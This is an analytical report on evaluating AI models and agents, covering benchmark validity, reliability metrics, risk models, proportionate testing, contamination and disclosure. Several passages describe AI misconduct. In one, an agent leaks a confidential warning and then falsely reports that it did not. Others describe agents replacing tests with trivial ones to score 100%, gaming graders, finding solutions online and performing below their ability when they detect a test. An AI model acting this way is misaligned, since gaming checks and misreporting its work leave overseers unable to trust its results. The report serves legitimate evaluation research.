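Model B was clearly the safest in both environments. On correctness, it came first in Singapore's environment, with 58%, and last in South Korea's, with 35%. The three South Korean scores are close, so their order may be due to chance, but B's drop between environments is probably too large for that. The model, tasks, criteria and judge were the same, so differences in the environments are the most likely explanation. Unrelated evaluators testing different products would have even less reason to expect comparable scores.

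The models met most of the individual criteria, but none was both fully correct and fully safe in more than 58% of its runs on either set of tasks. This gap is likely on long tasks. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria will meet all ten only about 60% of the time.

Marking correctness and safety separately was essential. In the delivery task, a pushy customer demanded the names and prices of the company's suppliers. In Singapore's environment, models A and C would have earned full marks on task success alone, because they did everything the task required in all ten runs, but both broke at least one safety rule in every run.

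In the subtler refund task, the company's records contained an internal warning about the customer, so the agent had to refer the case to a supervisor without mentioning the warning. In one run, the agent showed the customer the warning and then reported that it had not. A check of its stated intentions would have missed this failure, because the agent had reasoned correctly that it must keep the warning secret.

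An agent can also avoid a leak by never reaching the step where one could happen. If it never sends an email, for example, the test can't show whether it would have included a password. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety criterion as "not applicable" if the agent had not taken the action that would have tested it.

The judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of the checked criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. In the Network's larger exercise on agents, judges and people had disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The exercises are not directly comparable, but narrower questions probably improved agreement. For example, the institutes asked whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software) rather than "sensitive information".

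The model that played the user was less dependable. In one run it invented a confirmation number and flight details for a booking that the agent could not verify. Singapore also found that in about 5% of its runs the simulated user began to behave like an assistant. Giving the simulated user more background reduced such errors, but an evaluator who tests a whole system this way has to check the simulated user as well as the agent.

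### Reliability and faulty benchmarks

An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on another. In the Network's hacking tests, one model solved 57% of the tasks in the easier benchmark on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 49%. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy. They score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and average the scores across tasks.

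A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and 0.36 if the agent solves it four times out of five. Two agents with 80% accuracy can therefore differ in consistency. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks has a consistency of 1, while one that solves every task four times out of five has a consistency of 0.36.

The Princeton researchers divide reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, an agent's ability to predict its own failures, and safety, meaning how often an agent breaks the rules and how serious the consequences are. They told NIST that progress in reliability had been slow. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, which consists of research and office tasks for a general assistant. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing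 their meaning. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. A more basic limitation is that for each benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Their results therefore cannot show how much of the unreliability comes from the model and how much a better-designed system could remove.

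Faults in the benchmark itself can be just as misleading. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity requires that the grader report a success if and only if the agent has succeeded. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they examined, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

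On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time, more often than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customers in the benchmark ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the grader only checked that the booking database had stayed the same, so an agent that ignored the customer got the same mark as one that explained the rule. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could replace the tests with trivial ones and score 100% without solving any task.

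Realistic tests can break when their environment changes. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, partly on live websites. When those sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section broke, and one agent's score on that section came out 28 points too low. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise benchmark creators to freeze the environment at release. Rabanser and colleagues want evaluators to vary it, because real databases and tools change all the time. An evaluator can do both by keeping a frozen version for comparisons and altering a copy to see what breaks.

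### When a model test predicts a system's behaviour

None of these studies directly measured how well a model's benchmark score predicts the behaviour of a product built on it. The Network could begin with a fairly cheap experiment that tests the same models on the same harmful requests, first as chatbots and then as agents. In its earlier exercises, the Network changed the models and the tasks at the same time, so it cannot answer the question from those results.

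In a fuller study, evaluators might build five products, including a refund agent, on each of ten models, and record their predictions from the model tests before testing the products. Model tests would be a good substitute for product tests if the models ranked in much the same order in every product, including in environments built by different teams. The evaluators would also have to vary the filters, prompts and tools. If a new filter changed the rate of leaks more than a new model did, the model's score would be a poor guide to leaks. In the hacking tests, the Network used a statistical method that separates the effects of such factors.

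Evaluators should make a separate prediction for each kind of failure. A test of whether a model sticks to a document might predict how often a chatbot invents a refund policy, but it is less likely to predict how often the chatbot falsely reports a payment. They would also need records from real customers, since even a careful copy of a product can differ from the original in important ways.

The Singapore–Korea results suggest that some traits carry over between test setups better than others. Model B had the highest share of fully safe runs in both environments and on both institutes' tasks, while which model was most accurate depended on who ran the test. Three models are far too few to establish this pattern, but if it held more widely, a buyer could rely on model tests to find a careful model and would need a system test mainly to check whether it could do the job.

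## Whether to start from a risk, and how much testing is enough

Few evaluators have the resources to test every model and product in depth, so they have to choose what to test and when to stop. The questions that the Network's members left open in February 2026 include whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model and what evaluators should do first when resources are short.

### From a capability to a harm

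Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, use the example of a criminal who has an AI model search open-source software for flaws that nobody has reported, and then attacks through one of them. A risk model for this danger, the chain from the model's ability to the harm, might look like this:

1. The criminal gets access to a capable model and gets around its safeguards.
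2. The model finds an unknown flaw in the software.
3. The model writes a program that exploits the flaw.
4. The criminal finds an organisation that runs the software, and breaks in before anyone repairs it.
5. The criminal steals data or shuts down systems that people depend on.

A hacking benchmark typically measures links 2 and 3. The evaluator gives the model code in a sandbox and checks whether it can find and exploit the flaw. The benchmark does not measure whether criminals can get hold of the model, how quickly defenders repair their software or how much damage a break-in does.

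Suppose a criminal group examines 100 programs a year. Without AI it finds a usable flaw in 2 of them, and defenders repair 90% of such flaws in time, so the group succeeds on average once every five years. With a new model it finds flaws in 20 programs, and if defenders still repair 90% in time, it succeeds twice a year. But if defenders use the same model and repair 99% in time, the group is back to one success every five years, even though the model's benchmark score is the same.

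The benchmark is still useful. A model that cannot find or exploit flaws adds little to this danger, however slow the defenders are. If a model does well, the evaluator knows that someone should examine the other links.

### Whether every evaluation needs a risk model

The best argument for requiring risk models is that they keep evaluators from measuring abilities in the abstract. UK AISI wrote that good risk models tie an evaluation to concrete scenarios. Mougan and colleagues add that an AI model's outputs can have many effects, only some of them harmful, so an evaluator studying a risk has to consider the path from output to harm.

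A written chain also helps the evaluator choose a test. If she is worried about the criminal above, a benchmark on writing new programs is a poor fit, because the chain depends on finding flaws in other people's code. Critics can also see what she has assumed. Someone who expects defenders to work faster can say which link is wrong and by how much, which is hard to do if the only claim is that a model is "dangerous at hacking".

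But not every evaluation measures a risk, as UK AISI recorded in February. For example, a company comparing two models for its call centre wants to know which answers more questions correctly. If the evaluator had to supply a theory of harm, she would probably write an unnecessary paragraph.

Good risk models are also scarce. According to *A call for better risk modelling*, a post on the Alignment Forum, many essential AI risks have no generally accepted model, and most existing models are open to harsh criticism. The field is far behind nuclear engineering and aviation, where fault tree analysis is common. Engineers using this method start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. They can often put a probability on each fault because they have records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks.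 The numbers in the example above are invented, and an evaluator replacing them with real ones would have to guess at several.

The post presents this shortage as an opportunity for outside researchers, since the EU's Code of Practice should in theory oblige companies to take better published risk models into account. That is a reasonable long-term hope, but evaluators need an answer before the research is finished. A rough chain without probabilities is probably enough for most of them, because it shows which links a test covers without implying more precision than the evidence supports.

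A strict requirement to start from a risk could also narrow what evaluators look for. They can only link a test to a harm they have thought of, while a broad set of tests sometimes reveals an ability nobody expected. Government institutes in particular should keep some testing that doesn't start from a specific risk.

It seems best to decide whether a risk model is required based on what the evaluator claims. It should be required for any claim that a model is or is not dangerous, because the score alone cannot support either conclusion. An evaluator who reports that model A answers more billing questions than model B only needs to state the purpose of the test, which all ten members already ask for.

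The Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly asks evaluators to report "which opportunities or risks" a test concerns, and cites the EU AI Office's post on this point. The word "opportunities" allows for tests unrelated to harm. The Canadian institute does not say whether the EU AI Office would make risk models compulsory.

### Starting from the decision

INESIA, the French member of the Network, starts from a decision rather than a risk. According to UK AISI's July summary of its advice, evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise should first establish what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. They should then run light tests to see quickly whether any signal justifies going deeper, and state the limits of the work in their report.

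Suppose the broadband company will launch its chatbot unless it invents fees in more than 2% of its replies, and the evaluator has one week. She drops a planned test of the chatbot's writing style, because the company would launch with any style it has seen so far. She then checks 30 replies. If 5 of them contain invented fees, she can stop, because a chatbot with a true rate of 2% would produce that many or more in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. If she finds none, she needs to keep going, because it takes about 150 replies in total, all without invented fees, to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 2%.

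She can tell from the decision which test to run and how large it has to be. If the company cared only about rates above 10%, about 30 clean replies would have been enough.

INESIA's first question can be uncomfortable for the client. If the client has announced a launch date and would keep to it whatever the evaluator found, no result can change the decision, and the client is paying for reassurance. The evaluation could still be useful to someone else, such as a regulator, but the evaluator would then need to choose tests for that reader.

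The approach is less suited to institutes that track changes over time. A yearly test of hacking ability may not change anyone's plans for several years in a row, but a government that cancelled it for that reason might miss the year in which the ability rose sharply. The test could be said to inform a yearly decision about whether to issue a warning. By that standard, though, almost any test is relevant to some decision, so asking whether a test is relevant to one no longer helps anyone choose which tests to run.

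The members also limit how much time evaluators can save, since they agree that some quality checks should stay even when resources are short. These checks matter even for a light test. If a faulty grading program marks a capable model's answers as wrong, the evaluator will see no sign of the capability and stop testing, so no later test will correct the mistake. Spending half an hour reading transcripts could prevent this.

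### How much testing a regulator may demand

INESIA's advice is for evaluators deciding how to spend their own resources. But when a regulator orders companies to test, EU law requires its measures to be proportionate. Mougan and colleagues, writing in *Science*, tried to work out what proportionality means for tests of AI models. Half of the 22 authors work for the EU AI Office or the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, though the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) includes a disclaimer that their paper does not represent the AI Office's views.

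The principle of proportionality requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues turn each condition into a question about evaluations.

To be **suitable**, an evaluation has to provide enough information about the risk. There are four proposed criteria. The evaluation should be realistic, so a hacking test might include incomplete information and messy inputs. It should be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, which a saturated test can't do. It should be specific to the risk, for instance by testing an ability that an attacker would need. And it should be rigorous by the standards of measurement science. How fully an evaluation has to meet each criterion depends on the case.

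A test is **necessary** if no other evaluation would give at least as much information for a lower burden. The burden includes the cost of developing and running the test and how far it intrudes on the company's business, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. If a five-day test and an eight-day test are equally informative and equally intrusive, the regulator cannot demand the longer one. A twenty-day test that reveals more than either can still be necessary.

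Testing should be **balanced**, meaning that its burden should not clearly outweigh its benefit. A regulator would consider how likely and how severe the harm from the model is, how certain that estimate is, how large the company is, and whether the company created its own constraints. For example, a company that announced a launch for next week would presumably have a weak complaint about a two-week test.

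Their case study applies these conditions to the criminal who looks for unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing evaluation methods.

| Method | What the model has to do | What the result is good for | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after receiving the relevant pieces of code | Screening: a failure is informative, a success is only a weak sign of risk | Low |
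| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of tasks under conditions closer to a security expert's | Showing gradual progress and how the model fails | Higher, since several systems have to work together |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws from start to finish | More realistic and statistically firmer estimates | Apparently the highest |

Each of the three is useful because neither of the others can provide as much information with less burden. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval by default and move to the others if there were signs of higher risk. Mougan and colleagues recommend such tiered testing in general, starting with cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and continuing with harder ones until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Under the Code of Practice, the results of lighter tests can similarly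 lead to more extensive ones.

The first tier works only if the light test is easier than the real task. A model that cannot exploit a flaw even when given the right piece of code is unlikely to manage without that help. But a test can also cost less because the model gets few tools or a small token budget. Failure is then much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since a criminal could give the same model more of both. An evaluator who wants to use a light test to rule out danger should save money by making the tasks shorter and less realistic before she cuts the model's resources.

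Nobody seems to have published a detailed objection to the paper, but the paper itself concedes that there is no established way to determine how much information is enough, or when two evaluations are equally effective. One test may reveal more about finding flaws and another more about exploiting them. There is no single scale for ranking the two tests, so the choice is partly a value judgement. Until researchers develop better measures, a company can call almost any demanding test disproportionate and a regulator can call it necessary, with little evidence to settle the dispute. The regulator has some advantage because EU law allows it discretion in complex technical assessments. Mougan and colleagues also give considerable weight to the precautionary principle, which favours testing until the evaluators are adequately confident.

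Taking a company's size into account is harder to defend. A small company's model can help a criminal as much as a large company's can, so lighter tests for small companies could mean less protection against the same danger. The amount of testing also depends on the model's risk, which should stop a small company with a high-risk model from escaping the harder tests. However, regulators often cannot tell that a model is high-risk until someone has tested it. If a small company cannot afford a test, having a public institute run it would be safer than skipping it.

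A model's intended use can also be a reason for deeper testing. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend reserving the costly safety tests for models that reach a set level of capability or are meant for high-risk domains. A model for hospitals would then get these tests even if its capability scores were modest. Two of the three also worked on the *Science* paper, so the two papers are not independent support for tiered testing.

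### Screening ten models

Tiered testing can save time by reserving deep tests for the models that a light test flags. For example, an evaluator might have ten models to check for a dangerous ability, with a light test that takes 1 day per model and a deep test that takes 20. Deep tests for all ten would take 200 days. If she gives every model the light test first and it flags three, she needs 10 days for the light tests and 60 for the deep ones, or 70 in total.

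Suppose two of the ten models are dangerous, the light test catches 80% of such models, and the deep test never makes a mistake. On average, the light test misses 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 dangerous models. If its results for the two models are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

Screening saves time in almost any case, because it would take 190 days even with nine models flagged. It is harder to judge whether the time saved is worth the dangerous models missed. She has saved 130 days and let through 0.4 dangerous models, so deep-testing every model would take 325 extra days for each additional dangerous model found.

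For the broadband company, where "dangerous" means that a chatbot sometimes invents fees, 325 days of an expert's time is far too much. Customers will complain, and the company can refund them and fix the prompt. But if "dangerous" means that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, 325 days is very little compared with the possible harm, and the evaluator should test all ten models in depth if she can.

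It also matters whether anyone can undo a mistake. If a later test reveals a danger, a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, although some harm may already have happened. Nobody can recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. Open-source availability is therefore a good reason to send a model straight to the deep test, and Mougan and colleagues list it among the early signs of risk that could guide the choice of test.

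The evaluator can also lower the light test's threshold for flagging models. Suppose the lower threshold flags six models and catches 95% of the dangerous ones.

| Approach | Days | Dangerous models missed on average | Extra days per additional dangerous model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light test flags three | 70 | 0.4 | – |
| Light test flags six | 130 | 0.1 | 200 |
| Deep tests for all ten | 200 | 0 | 700 |

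The first reduction in misses takes far fewer days than the last. An evaluator who finds 325 days per model too many might still accept 200.

She might do better with a second, different light test for the seven models that the first one did not flag. That takes 7 days, plus perhaps 20 for one more deep test, which brings the total to 97 days. If the second test also catches 80% of the dangerous models among those seven, the average number of misses falls to 0.08. But this holds only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If the first missed a model because of a clumsy prompt, a second test with a similar prompt will probably miss it too.

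These comparisons all assume that 200 days are available, but INESIA's advice is for people who have less time. With only 70 days and no screening, an evaluator could give deep tests to three models chosen at random, and would find 0.6 of the two dangerous ones on average. With screening, she would find 1.6. The light test finds more of the dangerous models than anything else she has time to do, so using it does not sacrifice safety to save time.

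The 80% catch rate is the least reliable number in the example, because measuring it requires models already known to be dangerous, and there may be few of them. If a light test caught 8 out of 10 known cases, its true catch rate could be from about 44% to 97%, and it could miss an average of about 0.05 to 1.1 out of every two dangerous models. The rate can also fall when a new model has abilities that the test's designers did not anticipate, or when a model detects the test and performs below its ability.

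Evaluators can check the rate by occasionally giving a deep test to a model that the light test did not flag. If one of seven such models is dangerous, a single check has a one-in-seven chance of finding it, so the method is slow and institutes would do best to share the work. Until they have this evidence, evaluators should report that a light test found no sign of the ability, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model lacks it.

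## What to publish and what to withhold

In its post of 8 July 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be open by default. They should publish what others need to understand, judge and, where possible, repeat a test, and they should have a specific reason for anything they withhold. How much they disclose should also depend on how much harm the system could do.

### What a one-line result leaves out

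Suppose the broadband company's evaluator publishes only the sentence "Model A answered 83% of customers' questions correctly." She has left out most of the six items in the Canadian institute's minimum for a report.

| Missing from the report | What a reader cannot judge |
|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the score is relevant to a model that answers customers alone or to one that drafts replies for staff |
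| Method | Whether "correctly" means that a reply named the right fee or that a customer could have acted on it |
| Exact configuration | Whether a buyer would get the same version of the model, with the same prompt and settings |
| Uncertainty | Whether 83% is really better than another model's 80% |
| Limits | Whether the result also holds for complaints or for other languages |
| Conflicts of interest | Whether the company that makes Model A paid for the test |

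Readers need to know the intended setting partly because the number of attempts affects the result. If a model complies with forbidden requests on 1% of attempts, a test with one attempt per question will make it look safe, but someone who tries 300 wordings would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

The method includes the formula or code for the score, the version and prompt of any LLM judge, and how much of its grading people checked. Readers also need to know when the evaluator wrote the questions. The Canadian institute's example is "Who is the current Prime Minister of Canada?", which has a different correct answer after a change of government. A model might lose a mark for giving an answer newer than the answer key.

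### 83 correct answers out of 100

The Canadian institute wants confidence intervals in almost every report. In its guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also accepts standard errors or credible intervals. The Canadian example is a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. The simpler standard-error method gave 76% to 90% for the same score. The Canadian institute does not name its formula, but the Wilson interval produces its numbers:

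(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the score, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.83 and *n* = 100, the interval is (0.849 ± 0.076)/1.038, or 74.5% to 89.1%.

The Wilson interval contains every true score that would make a result of 83 unsurprising. It extends further below 83 than above it because scores closer to 50% vary more from one set of questions to another. It also works better for extreme results. If a model gets all 100 questions right, the simpler method gives a margin of zero, implying that the model could never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

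Strictly, the interval is a range for the model's true score on similar questions, though the institute describes it as the range of scores to expect if the test were repeated with such questions. A repeat test would have its own sampling error, so its score would fall outside the interval more than 5% of the time.

If a second model gets 87 right, its Wilson interval is 79% to 92%, which overlaps with the first model's. The Canadian institute warns that when intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. That is correct for these two scores, but overlap is an unreliable test. If each model had answered 1,000 different questions and scored the same percentages, the intervals would be 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%. These still overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

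When both models answer the same 100 questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help to separate them. The best case for the second model is that it got everything the first did plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance that all four favour the same model is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 0.125, which is too high to rule out luck. The second model would need six extra questions, with none lost, to bring that chance below 0.05.

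A mixed result is more likely. If the second model got ten questions right that the first missed, and missed six that the first got right, the p-value would be about 0.45. Readers cannot calculate the p-value from each model's percentage and interval. They need to know which questions each model got right, and an evaluator can publish that by question number without revealing the questions.

### Three reasons to withhold, and three audiences

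UK AISI summarised the Canadian post as "a case for maximum transparency", though much of it concerns what to keep back. The institute gives three reasons:

- **Dangerous content.** A test of knowledge about chemical weapons may contain correct answers about how to make them. The evaluator should publish how she created and checked the questions, with general information about them and perhaps some invented examples.
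- **Adversarial findings.** If testers get around a model's safeguards, a full account would help others do the same. The public version should describe the work only in general terms, and the evaluator has to consider what a reader could infer from it.
- **Contamination.** A model may learn the questions in training, after which the test no longer measures how it handles new ones.

How much to share also depends on who receives it. The Canadian institute divides recipients into the public, trusted bodies such as governments and the Network's members, and the system's developers or owners. Developers may need the details of a weakness to fix it.

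Evaluators should decide separately who can see each kind of material. Developers should be among the first to see adversarial findings but the last to see questions meant to stay out of training data, so a single ranking of audiences by trust would be wrong for one of the two.

The three reasons for withholding leave out client confidentiality, which many third-party evaluators will encounter first. The broadband company may not want competitors to read its internal refund rules, and its test cases may contain customers' names. Neither is dangerous in the Canadian sense. The evaluator can remove the names and summarise the rules, but she should say so, because a client might also use confidentiality to hide a poor result.

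### What governments share with one another

Even trusted bodies may withhold some information from one another. When the Network first met in 2024, its members committed to sharing research, test results and tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tried to make this commitment more specific for the two institutes with the best access to leading AI companies. She asks whether the information includes a company's secrets, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If both answers are no, she recommends sharing the information with the whole Network. If either is yes, she recommends against this, though the institutes might still share it with a close ally. Unclear cases depend on each government's priorities.

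| Thurnherr's category | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident, lessons in running an institute |
| "Gray Area" | Unfinished research, forecasts, detailed test methods, results shared after a model's release |
| "High Trust" | Results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

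Sharing helps institutes avoid repeating each other's work and reduces conflicting demands on companies. The main danger is leaks. If each institute had a 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 4% with two institutes and about 18% with ten. Even a bare result could help an attacker by showing which line of work is promising. Companies might also stop cooperating with an institute that passed on their secrets, which matters most where they give access voluntarily.

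The Canadian institute is more willing to share than Thurnherr. It names the Network's members as possible recipients of adversarial findings, while she puts detailed methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities in the middle category. Both allow for case-by-case judgement, so the practical difference may be small. The Network's guide and Inspect, its clearest shared products, belong to Thurnherr's easiest category, so they provide little evidence of how members handle the harder ones.

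She also warns that too much sharing could produce a "monoculture". If ten institutes use the same faulty test, all ten will get the same wrong answer and may take their agreement as confirmation.

Her categories are broad, and she expects the framework to need frequent changes. For example, an institute with a legal right to information would have less reason to worry about offending companies.

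### How contamination inflates a score

Contamination often happens by accident, when a company collects training data from sites that have copied a published benchmark. NIST uses a separate term, "solution contamination", for cases where a model finds the answer during the test, for instance by searching the internet. An evaluator can prevent that by blocking internet access, but cannot remove what a model has already learned.

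Suppose a model can solve 75% of questions of a certain kind and has memorised the answers to 60% of the public ones. It gets all the memorised questions right and 75% of the rest, so its score on the public questions is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 90%. A buyer who relies on that score will expect the model to get 90% of new questions right, when it will get about 75%.

Keeping some questions secret can reveal the problem. Suppose an evaluator wrote 400 questions, published 300 chosen at random and kept 100 secret. The model gets 90% on the public questions and 75% on the secret ones. The 15-point gap has a margin of about ±9 points, so it is probably not chance. With only 20 secret questions, the margin would be ±19 points, and she could not tell whether the gap was chance.

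She chose the secret questions at random so that they would be about as hard as the published ones. If they were harder, even an uncontaminated model would do worse on them. As a further check, she can test a model whose training ended before she published anything, which should do about equally well on both sets.

An evaluator who withheld no questions can still write a second version of the benchmark. *The benchmark leak* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends keeping the same difficulty and marking scheme but using examples created after the developer froze the training data.

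Another method uses a canary string, a unique random code that the evaluator puts in every copy of the test. If a model assigns this code a much higher probability than it assigns other random codes of the same length, it was probably trained on the test. The check requires access to the model's probabilities, which many outsiders lack. A developer could also delete the code and keep the questions, but according to tianpan.co, most contamination is probably accidental.

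US CAISI (2026) used public and private tests together when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, in April. These are some of its results, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison:

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% |
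| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language) | Private | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | Seen by few outsiders | 46% | 63% |

The model was about level with American models released two months earlier, according to DeepSeek's own figures. US CAISI put it about eight months behind the leading American models.

The pattern fits contamination but does not establish it, and US CAISI did not say contamination was the cause. The private tests measure different abilities from the public ones, so the model may be weaker at those. The model also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on a hacking benchmark that US CAISI did not list as held out. Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report, which could make a model look better even if it had never seen a test question. US CAISI avoided that problem by committing to its list of benchmarks in advance.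 To isolate contamination, it would have needed public and secret questions from the same benchmark.

### How many questions to hold back

Third-party evaluators still disagree about how much of a test to keep secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce contamination substantially, because developers can use published ones to generate more training data. With 300 examples, a company could have a model write thousands of similar questions. A model trained on those would also do better on the secret questions, which would shrink the gap between its scores on published and secret questions that reveals memorisation. Its score would overstate how well it handles problems that look different from the test.

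The argument for publishing more is that outsiders can find mistakes. Zhu and colleagues needed access to the tasks and graders to find grading faults in seven of ten agent benchmarks. A wrong answer in the key to a secret question may go unnoticed for years.

No single percentage of questions to withhold will suit every benchmark. To detect memorisation, an evaluator needs a large enough number of secret questions, whatever their share of the total. With 10,000 questions, she could withhold 1,000 and publish the rest. To guard against training on similar questions, she has to publish as little as possible, though even a few examples show what the test looks like.

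Secret questions also become less secret with use, because an evaluator who sends them to a company's service shows the company the questions, though not the answers. An evaluator can avoid this by running its own copy of the model, as US CAISI did with DeepSeek's model on cloud computers, but only if the model can be downloaded.

The Canadian institute thinks impartial third parties, including the Network's members, are well suited to holding secret test data. NIST has started a similar programme, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes as standardised, independent testing with blind data. NIST wrote in its road map that it was launching the programme with three tests and results from one model.

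### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot repeat a secret test. US CAISI checked that it had set up DeepSeek's model correctly by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which was possible because the questions were public. Outsiders cannot do the same with PortBench, although US CAISI plans to publish a detailed description. Readers have to take the 44% figure on trust from an American agency that compares American and Chinese models. This is not evidence of bias, but sceptics cannot check the figure themselves.

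A second trusted institute could run the same secret questions and publish whether it got the same result. In the joint test by Singapore and South Korea, one model came first for accuracy in one environment and last in the other. If only one institute had run the test, readers would have had no reason to doubt its ranking.

Evaluators should withhold questions about weapons, even though this prevents public replication, because a leak could do lasting harm and a few vetted institutes can still check the work. A leak would only make an ordinary mathematics benchmark a less useful test, so evaluators should publish enough of its questions for outsiders to find mistakes. The risk of contamination is smaller still for the broadband company's evaluator. No AI developer is likely to train a model on questions about one company's cancellation fees, so she can give her client the full set.

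### Report templates

A template could make omissions easier to notice. UK AISI reported in February that the Network's members considered templates an effective way to make results transparent and repeatable, though their flexibility remained an open question. The Canadian institute points to a template from US CAISI.

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues propose a checklist that evaluators can publish separately or build into an existing report. Evaluators would use it to justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and report on six subjects. To see how much evaluators already disclose, the researchers scored 20 reports that developers and third parties published on advanced models between 2023 and early 2025. For each subject, a report got 2 points for full coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none.

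| Subject | What the card asks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| What | Scope and purpose, and what would make the findings out of date | 1.25 |
| How | Procedure and meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Review | Independent checks and a way to send corrections | 1.10 |
| Who | Evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access | Access to the model, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
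| Integrity | How the evaluators got the job and who paid them | 0.15 |

Only three reports included anything on integrity, mostly about people hired to provide a human baseline. Even the joint reports by the British and American institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 scored 0 on integrity. None of the 20 reports included what would make its findings out of date, which for the broadband company might be any change to the chatbot's prompt.

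The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could get full marks for review. The sample is small and predates the Network's guide, and reports may have improved since. But evaluators had little official pressure to disclose more. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, policies and other frameworks, of which eight called for reporting on integrity and only two called for reporting on access.

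Unlike the Canadian minimum, the audit card includes the evaluator's time and access and an expiry condition. Both would help readers interpret a negative result, since finding nothing in five days supports a much weaker claim than an unqualified "we found nothing".

A strict template makes reports easier to compare, but the Canadian institute worries that it could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. For example, if a template had one box for "accuracy", an evaluator testing how an agent handles refunds might report the share of correct payments and leave out the identity checks the agent skipped. A very loose template, however, would let evaluators leave out anything embarrassing.

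Reports with fixed headings and flexible content seem the best compromise. The evaluator's identity, funding and access matter in any test, so every report should cover them. Methods vary too much for one form, and Staufer and colleagues likewise refer evaluators to separate guidance for each kind of test. If an evaluator withholds something, she should say so under the relevant heading and explain why, so that readers know the omission was deliberate.

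Small organisations may not have time to write more detailed reports. Some of the ten experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. A long form therefore also needs a short summary. A template cannot ensure that the entries are true. Other industries deal with false disclosures through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action.

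## Whether a test score shows how a model will behave in use

A benchmark score may not predict what a model will do for real users, even if the evaluator chose a sound benchmark, ran it properly and reported it fully. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats two of the causes as problems to debug. A model may score points without doing the task, and it may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Researchers call the second problem evaluation awareness.

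To deal with cheating, the Network recommends switching off internet access where a task does not need it, sealing off the test environment and using language models to search transcripts for cheating. If a model expresses awareness that it is being tested, the Network asks evaluators to report this and discuss how it might affect the result. Unlike the measures against cheating, which can repair a test, this reporting mostly just warns readers that the result may be unreliable.

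### Scoring without solving the task

In late 2025 US CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. This definition applies whether or not the model broke a stated rule. The agency found both solution contamination and grader gaming, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended work.

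| Benchmark | What some agents did | Runs solved by cheating (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found published solutions online | 0.3% |
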